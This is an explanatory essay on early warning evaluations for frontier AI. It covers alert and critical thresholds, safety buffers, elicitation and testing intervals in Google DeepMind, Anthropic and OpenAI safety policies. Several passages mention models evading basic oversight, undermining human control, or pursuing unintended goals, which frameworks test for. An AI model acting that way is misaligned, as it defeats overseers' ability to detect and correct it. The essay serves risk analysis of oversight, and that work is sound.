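# Early warning evaluations for frontier AI

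## What an early warning evaluation is

An early warning evaluation tests whether an AI model is getting close to a dangerous capability, so that its developer has time to prepare safeguards. To leave that time, the developer sets the test's threshold below the level of skill it considers dangerous. Developers are concerned about severe dangers, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure.

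Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how Google's AI laboratory tested its new model, Gemini 3 Pro, on hacking exercises at the level of an experienced security professional. Each exercise tests a single skill that an attacker needs, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability, and counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 10 to 200 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven of the twelve exercises in the hardest group, while the earlier Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. (The eleven include two in which the model found an unintended shortcut, because the laboratory's experts judged that it could probably have succeeded without one.) That score put the model over Google DeepMind's alert threshold.

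Google DeepMind had expected these exercises to become too easy and had worked with an outside partner on a harder set. Each new exercise simulates a complete attack, in which the attacker has to scout the target, break in, map the network and then break in further. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the thirteen. Google DeepMind concluded that the model still fell short of the level it was guarding against, but kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution. Less than a year later, it could not rule out that a newer model, Argon, was approaching that level without its safeguards, according to the safety report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

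### The terms

Both sets of hacking exercises are dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a test should measure how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a specified harm. A model can score well on a test without bringing anyone closer to causing harm. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage physical work.

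The critical threshold is the capability level at which a model without added safeguards could contribute to severe harm. Google DeepMind, which calls it a Critical Capability Level, sets one by tracing the main paths through which a model could lead to such harm and identifying the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. Capability is easier to evaluate than risk, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, which helps explain why the approach has spread. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities, lists capability thresholds among the shared components of twelve developers' policies. The name varies, and *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, uses "enabling capability thresholds".

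The alert threshold is a capability level, set in advance below the critical threshold, at which the early warning evaluation counts as tripped. The gap between the two thresholds is the safety buffer. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) describes the same arrangement as a Yellow Line that comes before a Red Line. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current version of the company's safety policy, adds "Tracked Capability Levels", which are easy to confuse with alert thresholds. They mark the point where a model could cause a smaller harm ("significant" but not "severe"), whereas an alert threshold marks the point where a model is getting close to being able to cause severe harm.

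Capability has no natural unit, so developers need a proxy for how much a model has improved. One is effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data. A company can raise effective compute without using more chips by finding a better way to train. According to the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, a sixfold rise in effective compute would correspond to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large.

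An evaluation round is one complete run of the test suite on one version of a model, and the test interval is the time, effective compute or other progress between two rounds. Each round tests a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during or after training, which may not be the version released to the public. For example, Google DeepMind ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. After general capability checks showed no material change, it ran only limited additional tests on the final version.

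Elicitation covers the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and running time that testers use to bring out what a model can do. In the hacking exercises, Gemini 3 Pro could run commands and scripts and search the web, inside software that prompted it to plan and revise its plans. With less help it might have solved fewer exercises. Under-elicitation means getting a result below what the model could achieve with better elicitation, and it is a risk for every result in this field. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states that dangerous-capability evaluations need sufficient elicitation to measure anything. In a talk on Google DeepMind's tests, *Dangerous Capability Evals*, one of the company's researchers recalled that a few weeks of deliberate effort had raised the same models' scores by roughly another 30 percent.

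A mitigation is a measure that lowers the risk from a capable model. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them may be able to remove the safeguards. Deployment mitigations include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for misuse and checking users' identities. Some mitigations have to be ready before release, because internal deployment (use of the model inside the company that built it) can start earlier and has its own risks.

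### Three questions about a model

A developer can use a dangerous-capability evaluation to assess whether a model has crossed the critical threshold, is safely below it, or could cross it before the next round of evaluation.

To show that a model has crossed the threshold, testers need tasks about as hard as the harm itself, like the thirteen complete attacks. Such tests are hard to build. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, the researcher conceded that soon after the first framework, the company's suite was "definitely not at the threshold". The researcher wanted harder tests partly because only those would convince others that it was time to act.

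Easier tasks can show that a model is safely below a capability threshold, provided that the harm requires the skill they test. Google DeepMind reasons this way about AI research, using a benchmark of machine-learning tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. The tasks cover a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to speed up the field by much, though a high score doesn't establish that a model could. When the evidence no longer shows that a model is safely below the threshold, developers say that they cannot rule the capability out. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its highest cyber level. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It tightened its controls and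 paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. Because the finding concerned the critical threshold itself, OpenAI was fitting controls to a model that might already have had the capability.

Only the question of whether the model could cross the capability threshold before the next round of testing is about early warning. It concerns a later checkpoint that may not exist yet, while the other two questions concern the checkpoint being tested. The answer therefore depends on the pace of progress and the date of the next test as well as on today's score. The same score of eleven out of twelve would be reassuring if models improved slowly and alarming if they improved fast. For this reason, Google DeepMind reserves the right to test more often, or to move the alert threshold, when faster progress makes the safety buffer too thin.

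A test set at the critical threshold cannot give early warning. Suppose a developer tests a model every three months, using only complete attacks, and in March the model fails all of them. A far weaker model would have failed them all too, so the model could be two years from the threshold or a week from it. If it is a week away, the developer will not find out until June, when the model will have had the dangerous capability for most of three months. The delay between a model crossing a threshold and the first test that shows it is the detection lag.

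Let *c* be the model's capability, *C* the critical threshold and *g* the most that the model could gain before the next round of testing. The developer needs to know whether *c* ≥ *C* − *g*, but a test at the critical threshold shows only whether *c* ≥ *C*. The developer therefore needs tasks on which a model at *C* − *g* already scores better than a weaker one.

Partial credit would reduce the problem. Testers could count how many stages of an attack the model completes and watch the number rise, although this would mean adding easier tests inside the hard one. A suite can also be too easy. Every suite has a test ceiling, the level above which it can no longer distinguish between models, and the model had nearly reached the ceiling of Google DeepMind's older set by solving eleven of its twelve hard exercises. That set alone could show that a warning was due, but not how much more the model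 might be able to do, so the laboratory needed the new attacks to check that the model was still below the critical threshold.

### Where the idea and the name come from

The idea appears in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper with 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. The paper focuses on harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It proposes dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, and alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. Its table of dangerous capabilities has nine entries, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and a model's ability to spread copies of itself.

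Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers look for "early warning signs" in weaker models before a large training run. These include both earlier releases and small experimental models, and the developer uses them to try to forecast how the planned model will score. During the run, the developer tests again at regular intervals, and bad enough results should delay or pause the run. They also recommend tests with a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers can follow a capability as it nears a possible danger threshold, and methods that bring out latent abilities. To show why such methods are needed, they cite GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that getting it to reason step by step made it much better at some tasks. They acknowledge that tests will miss some risks, and warn that too much faith in the results could itself lead to unsafe releases.

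Anthropic made regular testing company policy in September 2023 with its first Responsible Scaling Policy. That November, in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, its chief executive described the policy as a set of if-then rules and credited the Alignment Research Center with the original suggestion (Amodei, 2023). If a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic will not deploy it or train stronger ones until specified safeguards are in place. The policy requires tests at regular intervals as training compute grows. The argument for frequent testing was that general progress is predictable but the arrival of a particular skill is not, so a developer that tests rarely could create a dangerous capability without knowing it.

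Google DeepMind officially adopted the name in May 2024, when it committed to a set of "early warning evaluations" with a "pass" condition that would flag when a model might reach a critical threshold before the next round of evaluations. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the company would run the tests often enough to "have notice before that threshold is reached". "Pass" was an awkward term for a warning, and Google DeepMind replaced it with "alert threshold" in the second version of the framework, in February 2025.

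The meaning has since broadened. In the April 2026 glossary, Google DeepMind defines early warning evaluations as tests that determine how near a model is to a threshold, and adds that they give the most direct evidence of whether the model has reached it. This definition covers all three questions. Only the alert threshold is now forward-looking, and it may draw on expert judgement as well as test scores. So when a company reports that it ran its early warning evaluations, readers still need to know where the alert threshold was and when the next round was due.

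### What a timely warning depends on

A warning is useful only if the developer can carry out its response within the lead time, which is the time between the warning and the model crossing the critical threshold. The alert threshold has to be far enough below the critical one, and the developer has to run evaluations often enough, to leave time for that response.

If one of these falls short, the warning can fail even when the others are adequate. Suppose a model needs six months to get from the alert threshold to the critical threshold, and the developer tests every three months. In the worst case, the model crosses the alert threshold the day after a round. The developer doesn't find out until the next round, when only three months of lead time remain. If the safeguards take five months to build, the warning is correct but comes too late. The developer could fix this by widening the buffer,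 testing more often, or starting on the safeguards earlier.

The six months are also the least certain number in this example. Under-elicitation makes a model look further from danger than it is, so part of the buffer is already gone when the six months begin. Progress may not be steady either. A capability jump, meaning a rise between two evaluation rounds that is larger than the buffer allows for, would take a model past both thresholds with no warning in between.

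Preparing safeguards takes longer than a policy document might suggest. Amodei told the summit in 2023 that several Anthropic teams, including security, had needed to greatly expand their hiring to have a reasonable chance of finishing the next level of safeguards before the models that would require them. A developer that runs out of time can still pause. Google DeepMind's first framework said that if a model reached the test thresholds before mitigations were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold, or add protocols such as more precise tests. Pausing development gives a company more time to prepare for its own model, but at a commercial cost that it might have avoided with a wider buffer, more frequent rounds of testing, or an earlier start on the safeguards.

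## How far below the danger level the alarm is set

A developer that wants time to respond has to decide how far below the danger level to set the alarm. In the first versions of their safety policies, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (2023) both set this margin at 6x in effective compute, meaning that a model at the critical threshold would have six times the effective compute of a model at the alert threshold. The gap between tests uses up most or all of that margin.

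### The condition for a timely warning

Let *C* again be the critical threshold and *A* the alert threshold, both on a logarithmic scale of effective compute, where every doubling is a step of the same length. The safety buffer is then *B* = *C* − *A*. The condition that follows is derived from these definitions by arithmetic and is not taken from any developer's policy.

In the worst case, the model scores just under the alert threshold on the day of an evaluation round, so no alarm goes off. Because of under-elicitation it is stronger than its score suggests, by a distance *u*, and its true position is *A* + *u*. Before the next round it gains *g*, the growth in one test interval. The next round sets off the alarm, with the model now at *A* + *u* + *g*. The developer starts on its response, and by the time the safeguards are ready the model has gained a further *r*. The warning came in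 time only if the model is still no further than *C*, which means that

*B* ≥ *g* + *u* + *r*

Adding on a logarithmic scale is the same as multiplying the factors. Suppose effective compute grows fourfold between rounds, weak elicitation hides a factor of two, and the safeguards take five months to build while effective compute grows tenfold a year. Growth over those five months is a factor of about 2.6, so the buffer has to be 4 × 2 × 2.6, or about 21x. These inputs are illustrative, but none of them is extreme.

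The size of *u* depends partly on who else might use the model. Google DeepMind says its tests have to be conservative because outsiders may put far more effort into bringing out a capability than its own testers do. It makes an exception for the thresholds on AI research, because it doesn't expect any outside group to work significantly harder than Google at bringing out that capability. For those thresholds, it can also look at how much its models are already speeding up its own researchers.

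Halting development removes *r*, because the model stops improving. The halt has to cover everything that makes the model more capable, including fine-tuning and new tools. It has to last from the start of testing until the safeguards are ready, since a model that keeps training during the tests and analysis keeps gaining capability. A halt works only while the model is still inside the company. Once a model is public or stolen, the developer can't stop other people from finding better ways to use it. Even a perfect halt leaves *g* and *u*, so the developer in the example would still need a buffer of 8x.

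The condition sets a minimum distance, so a developer needs evidence that a model at the alert threshold is *at least* that far from the critical threshold. Evidence that the model is probably within 6x of the critical threshold doesn't show this, because a model that is 1.1x away is also within 6x.

### Two policies with the same buffer

In a footnote to its first framework, Google DeepMind promised tests that it was "confident" a model would pass before coming within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the critical threshold. It also aimed to test its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Because the buffer equals the testing interval on both scales, growth between two rounds can use up the whole buffer, and the condition holds only if *u* and *r* are both zero.

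In the worst case, the alarm would go off just as the model reached the critical threshold, leaving no lead time, even under two assumptions that could be used to defend the design. The first is that Google DeepMind's confidence already allowed for weak elicitation, so the 6x included *u*. The second is that the company would stop development the moment the alarm went off, making *r* zero. If the company instead used its option to continue with extra protocols, *r* would have to be added back into the sum.

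A further problem is that effective compute and fine-tuning time are tracked separately. A model could gain 5x in effective compute and two and a half months of fine-tuning without being due for a test on either measure. Together, these gains might improve its capabilities more than 6x growth in effective compute alone.

Anthropic left more room in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. It committed to testing after every 4x increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools, and it aimed for a buffer of 6x. Dividing six by four leaves a factor of 1.5 for *u* and *r* together. Anthropic intended this remainder to let training continue safely while staff ran the tests. On a fixed set of chips, a training run that reached the point of testing after 40 days would grow by another factor of 1.5 in the next 20 days, so staff would have 20 days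 to finish the tests and reach a decision. Anthropic would then pause unless the safeguards were ready, so building them would add nothing to *r*.

Anthropic also expected the buffer to cover under-elicitation. If staff later found that a model already on sale could pass the tests, the company expected that in most cases the buffer would make it unnecessary to withdraw the model. It's hard to see how a factor of 1.5 could cover both three weeks of training and a serious flaw in elicitation. Such a flaw could easily arise, because Anthropic's definition of a dangerous model included whatever someone could add through fine-tuning and better tools for less than 1% of the training cost. Tests without that extra work would understate the model's abilities from the start. For more dangerous models, Anthropic suggested that it might test after every 2x, or widen the buffer to allow for faster progress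 in such techniques. Testing after every 2x with the same buffer would have left a factor of three.

All of this assumes that the 6x buffer was real. When Anthropic replaced the policy in October 2024, it listed where it had fallen short in the first year, including that its tests in one domain, which it did not name, "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". Anthropic's techniques did not let it predict the buffer confidently, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

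The admission matters more than its place in a list of minor lapses suggests. If the true buffer in that domain was 4x instead of 6x, there was no margin left. If it was 3x, a model could have crossed the critical threshold between two rounds of testing, even though Anthropic ran them on schedule. The same review found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have hidden much. Still, of the two policies, only Anthropic's had left any margin, and two of the terms in its condition, *B* and *u*, rested on judgement.

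### Why a score is not a distance

To set a 6x buffer, a developer has to know what a model with one-sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one would score on the test. Suppose three models with 1, 4 and 16 units of effective compute solve 10%, 30% and 60% of a set of tasks, and the alert threshold is 50%. Interpolating between the last two results on a log scale puts the alert threshold at about 10 units. For a 6x buffer, the critical threshold has to be at 60 units or more.

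The three scores can't show whether it is. No model with 60 units exists yet, and nobody knows how well such a model would carry out the harmful activity itself, which is harder than the tasks in the test. The developer could check the conversion only after a model had crossed the critical threshold, which is too late for an early warning.

Converting a score into effective compute is also unreliable. Anthropic proposed to track effective compute through general measures of performance, such as how well a model predicts unseen text. A model can get steadily better at predicting text while a particular skill barely improves and then rises quickly. Fine-tuning for a task, or better tools, can raise the score on that task far more than any general measure. Models with the same effective compute can therefore get different scores, and can be at different distances from danger even when their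 scores match.

Scores near the top or bottom of the scale are even less informative. If a model solves 2% of the tasks, a model with half its effective compute might solve 1% or none, and testers could not tell these results apart with only a few dozen tasks. There is also no reason to expect a 6x increase to have the same effect in every domain. It might take a model from hopeless to competent at writing exploits but make little difference to its help with laboratory work. A single buffer for all domains is easy to write into a policy, but it will give more warning in some domains than in others.

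### Building the alert threshold from easier tasks

Developers can't set the buffer directly in units of compute, so they set it by choosing the tasks and the score that counts as an alarm. Anthropic described one version in an appendix to its first policy. The danger was a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and survive in the real world without human help. The tests would use simpler tasks that were precursors to that ability, each of which a competent expert could finish in roughly two to eight hours. One of the five placeholder tasks was to write a simple worm that spreads to almost undefended machines, and another was to add a feature to a popular piece of web software.

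The scoring was also lenient. A task counted as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved. The alarm would go off once the model passed half of the tasks, or three of the five. Each try had a budget of about $1,000, roughly the cost of an expert's working day, and a person would check the transcripts for trivial causes of failure. Anthropic wrote that it had chosen the 50% mark to implement the safety buffer, but it gave no calculation linking this mark to 6x. It chose the mark based on a judgement that a model at this level would still be well short of the danger level.

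Tests of simpler tasks give early warning because a complete harmful project usually needs many steps to go right. Suppose an attack has four independent stages and a model succeeds at each one half of the time. It completes the whole attack only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), so tests of single stages show clear progress while the complete attack still nearly always fails. But the warning period can be short. If the model improves to 80% per stage, it completes the attack 41% of the time, more than six times as often.

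Real attacks also require a model to plan, remember what it has found and connect one stage to the next, and tests of single skills leave most of that out. These tests are therefore likely to trigger an alert early. Google DeepMind's single-skill exercises did so for Gemini 3 Pro, which still failed every complete attack. A developer that knew how closely scores on the two kinds of test were correlated could set the alert threshold quite high on the single-skill tests. The less it knows, the lower it has to set the threshold to be safe. Having tasks at several levels therefore helps, and *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it, so that testers can follow the model's progress.

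Scores alone rarely settle whether a model has reached a threshold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* also calls for expert consensus on whether the measured capability exceeds the threshold, and a justification for why that capability makes the harm more likely. Google DeepMind's current alert thresholds can draw on such judgement. The company no longer publishes a number for the buffer, and says only that it sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than critical ones. A fixed number would in any case fit badly with its current schedule, which depends on new models and material changes in capability rather than on a fixed amount of compute between full assessments.

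Dropping a number that nobody could measure is more honest than keeping it, but outsiders can no longer repeat the calculation in the previous section that gave a margin of zero. They also can't check whether the buffer has shrunk from one model to the next. Expert judgement also gets harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

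The critical threshold is often vague, so even with better tests, a company can't measure how far below it the alarm is set. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve companies against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored less than 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and many of their thresholds used words such as "severe" with no measurable condition.

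### The price of a wider buffer

A wider buffer helps with this uncertainty by giving more notice, but it also sets off the alarm on weaker models, some of them far below the danger level. If models grow 4x between rounds, a 6x buffer sets off the alarm one or two rounds before a model reaches that level. A 100x buffer sets it off three or four rounds before, and the developer may then spend a year or more under restrictions it doesn't yet need.

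An alert threshold is meant to be reached while a model is still safe, so an alarm on a safe model is not necessarily a false alarm. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry in an archive of companies' published terms, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had before it, and both stayed below the critical level. Neither result shows that the threshold was too low. It would be too low if models kept reaching it for many rounds without getting near the critical level, which nobody can know at the time of the first alarm.

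In its first policy, Anthropic defined a test as "overly conservative" if it created a buffer of more than 6x. If such a test had raised an alarm, Anthropic would still have had to pause training (unless the next level of security was already in place), analyse the model, write new tests and amend the policy before it could continue. A company that does this for two false alarms has a strong reason to set the next threshold higher.

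Uncertainty about the buffer makes the trade-off worse. Suppose a developer estimates its buffer at 6x but could be wrong by a factor of three either way. The true buffer could be as small as 2x, and with a test every 4x, a model could then cross the critical threshold before anyone saw a warning. To be confident of at least 6x, the developer has to aim for 18x. But then the true buffer could be as large as 54x, in which case the alarm would go off nearly three test intervals before the crossing. Better forecasts would give the developer the same protection with fewer false alarms, so the missing predictions in Anthropic's review are a problem even if no model ever crosses the threshold without warning.

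Failing to notice that a model has crossed the danger level is worse than pausing needlessly, because it could kill thousands of people, while a needless pause wastes money and time. Stelling and colleagues argue that safety margins are necessary because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly and some of the harms could be irreversible, so the industry can't rely on learning from accidents as aviation did. This favors a wide buffer, but only if companies keep to it. A buffer so wide that its alarms seem meaningless may protect less than a narrower one that staff take seriously.

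Developers can ease the trade-off by testing in two stages. Anthropic suggested starting with something like a multiple-choice test and running the thorough evaluation only if the model did well. The first threshold can then be very low, because reaching it only triggers more testing, and any more disruptive response depends on the harder test. Google DeepMind's two sets of hacking exercises work in much the same way. But the second stage takes time. If training continues during that stage, the time adds to *r*, and if the harder test doesn't exist yet, the developer has to build it after the alarm goes off.

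### Tracked Capability Levels

Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. These levels mark significant but not severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan explain in an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that the company added them to spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner.

Google DeepMind has set two such levels so far. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and is worded much like the critical threshold in the same field. The level and the threshold both describe a model that helps people with low to medium resources, but they differ in how much harm could result. The other level covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to find and use relevant details of its own situation. A model reaches this level when, without further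 mitigations, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This wording is somewhat cautious, because missing evidence is enough for a model to reach the level. The GovAI reviewer still finds the definition too vague, and notes that it's unclear which tests would determine whether a model has reached the level.

Google DeepMind treats a model at a Tracked Capability Level less strictly than one at a Critical Capability Level. It assesses the risk that remains after mitigations, scaling the assessment to the smaller harm, and does not require a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. For stealth and situational awareness, it repeats the assessment periodically and includes risky internal uses, such as having the model build the company's own security systems. A model that evades oversight could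 do harm in those uses before it is released.

Google DeepMind uses early warning evaluations to judge how near a model is to a Tracked Capability Level, but it defines alert thresholds only for Critical Capability Levels. It has therefore not committed to an alarm that goes off before a model can do significant harm, and it may not learn that a model has reached a Tracked Capability Level until afterwards.

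For the critical threshold, though, a Tracked Capability Level in the same field can work as an extra warning. A model will presumably be able to help with a smaller biological attack before it can help someone cause severe harm. If Google DeepMind builds safeguards at the lower level, part of the work will already be done when a model reaches the alert threshold, which reduces *r*. It is hard to say how much notice this adds because, as the GovAI reviewer points out, the framework does not define the boundary between significant and severe harm. If the two levels are close together, a model could pass both between one assessment and the next.

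Cyberattacks and manipulation have no Tracked Capability Level, so Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses them only against the critical thresholds. It assesses weapons and loss of control separately at the lower, tracked level. Google DeepMind's models have already reached the alert threshold for cyber, which is still the only formal step below the critical threshold.

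## How often the tests must run

In the buffer condition, *g* is how much a model's capability increases between two rounds of testing. A developer can keep *g* small without slowing down by testing more often. It needs a rule for when to test next, which can be based on effective compute, elapsed time, or an event such as a new model or a measured gain in capability. Each kind of rule misses some improvements that another would catch, so the early policies combined compute with elapsed time.

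### Counting effective compute

A compute rule is most useful during a single large training run. Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days on a fixed set of chips, and the finished model will have ten times the effective compute of the last model it tested. The new model matches the old one's effective compute on day 10 and reaches four times that amount on day 40. Anthropic's first policy called for a test after every 4x increase, even in the middle of training, so it would have required one on day 40. A company that tested only every three months might not test until day 90, when the new model would have nine times the old one's effective compute. If the old model was just below the alert threshold, a 6x buffer would run out on day 60.

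Progress over longer periods is slower than this, and annual growth rates can be used to convert an interval measured in compute into months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version of the policy, estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grew 4.2x a year from about 2018 to May 2024, and that more efficient algorithms contributed another 2.8x a year. It cites Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, for both figures. Anthropic adds an informal estimate of 3x a year for improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools. Training compute and algorithms multiply to about 12x a year, and all three factors to about 35x.

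If effective compute grows by a factor of *G* a year, tests run at every *k*-fold increase are 12 × ln *k* / ln *G* months apart. At 35x a year, tests run at every 4x increase are 12 × 1.39 / 3.56, or about 4.7, months apart.

| Growth per year | 2x interval | 4x interval | 6x interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12x | 3.3 months | 6.7 months | 8.7 months |
| 35x | 2.3 months | 4.7 months | 6.0 months |
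| 1,000x | 1.2 months | 2.4 months | 3.1 months |

The last row shows the pace that Anthropic's 2024 policy defines as a dramatic acceleration, with two years of average progress in one. At the two slower rates, a 4x interval lasts about five to seven months and a 6x interval about six to nine. So at the average pace, the three-month rule in Anthropic's first policy would always have required a test before the 4x rule did. The 4x rule added protection only when a training run progressed much faster than average, as in the 100-day example.

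Compute has also become a worse measure of progress since 2024. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which lets the company release better models more often. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released about six months earlier. A rule based only on raw training compute would not have required a new test of GPT-5.

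Effective compute is supposed to correct for this by including better methods. But a count of chips and hours doesn't measure the value of a new method. The developer has to run the model on a set of tasks and estimate how much extra compute would have produced the same gain, so the compute rule depends on a capability test. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets, in areas such as coding and science, and called the choice of method an open research question.

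Another problem is that a finished model can solve harder tasks without more training if it has longer to reason or more attempts. If the price of running the model falls by half, an attacker can afford twice as many attempts, even though the model's effective compute hasn't changed.

### Counting months

Testing on a fixed schedule catches improvements that nobody knows how to measure. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a new full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and tools, because the company had no metric for their combined effect. The schedule also covers models that have been on sale for a while, which can become more capable in practice as people learn to use them.

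Dates are also easy to check. Anthropic could report in its review of its first year that a round was three days late, but no one could measure a delay that precisely against a 4x rise in effective compute.

The weakness of a calendar interval is that the amount of progress in a month can vary. Growth of 35x a year comes to about 5.9x over six months, while growth of 1,000x a year comes to about 32x. OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement describes a similar acceleration, in which AI helps produce a new generation of models in as little as four weeks, five times as fast as in 2024. At that pace, a six-month interval would span six generations. A compute interval gets shorter in calendar time as progress speeds up, but someone has to decide to shorten a calendar interval.

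Using both rules together helps, but a model can still stay just below both limits. At Anthropic's estimate of 3x a year, improvements after training are worth about 1.3x in three months and 1.7x in six. Without being due for a test, a model could therefore have gained almost 4 × 1.3, or about 5.3x, under the first policy and almost 6.9x under the second. The first figure is within a 6x buffer and the second isn't, though Anthropic stopped promising a 6x buffer in the same revision. Both figures depend on an informal estimate, and a higher one could push even the first figure above 6x.

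### Waiting for a new model or a measured gain

Google DeepMind now runs its tests in response to events. Under its April 2026 framework, it does a full assessment before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, although it can skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions of the same model, staff first check whether capabilities have changed materially, usually at the end of a post-training run. They look at where the version came from, its size, the kinds of input it handles and its general benchmark scores. They do a new full assessment only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google DeepMind believes the gain could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

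This rule can trigger a round of tests after gains from any source, including reinforcement learning, and it doesn't require one for a model that has barely changed. Google DeepMind also compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment. If it compared each version only with the previous one, ten small updates could each look immaterial but add up to a large gain.

The rule is weaker when a dangerous skill improves but general benchmark scores hardly change. Under the framework, Google DeepMind may then run lighter versions of its early warning evaluations to confirm that the model is still below the threshold, but it does not have to. An event rule also does not cover a released model that becomes more dangerous because users have built better tools for it, since there is no new version to test. The company has to rely on monitoring after release for that.

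An event rule also makes the alert threshold harder to set, because setting it requires knowing how much a model could gain before the next full assessment. A 4x rule limits that gain, but under an event rule it might be 2x or 20x, depending on what the company decides to train. Google DeepMind can test checkpoints during development, but its framework doesn't specify how much progress makes a test mandatory.

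### From fixed numbers to judgement

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, reportedly had the shortest compute interval of these policies, with tests at every 2x increase. At the historical rates in the table above, that would have meant a round of tests every two to three months. The companies have since moved away from such numbers, including in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The OpenAI document describes how the company meets its legal duties and applies alongside the Preparedness Framework.

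| Policy | When a new round of tests is due |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, first framework (December 2023) | Reportedly after every 2x in effective compute |
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (September 2023) | "after every 4x jump in effective compute", including during training, and every 3 months |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 (October 2024) | After a gain of "4x or more in Effective Compute", or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation |
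| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No fixed interval |
| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 (May 2024) | Aims for "every 6x in effective compute" and "every 3 months of fine-tuning progress" |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 (February 2025) | "regularly", and for a model that could show an "exceptional increase in capabilities" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Before the first external release of a new model, and again after a material capability increase |
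| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Before deployment and during development, with "periodic deeper dives" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Before deployment, and possibly at other points in a model's life |

The newer rules suit the way companies now build models better than rules based on compute do, but it is much harder to show that a company has broken them. An outsider could in principle find out that Anthropic had missed a three-month deadline, whereas deciding whether a gain was "material" would depend on the company's judgement of its own model.

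Anthropic's current policy still contains a three-to-six-month interval, but it applies to publishing Risk Reports. Each report covers all the company's public models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. The report has to include evaluation results for each of these models, but the policy doesn't say how recent the results must be, so the tests may run less often than the reports come out.

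Each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic added this allowance in July 2026 so that the reports could be thorough without rushing to include very recent changes. If something changes the day after the coverage date, and the next report comes six months after the last, readers might not learn of it for about seven months.

Anthropic must publish sooner when changes are large. It must publish an analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) or from automated research. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, and the policy sets no deadline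 for making it, so an internal model could go untested for two months without the period starting.

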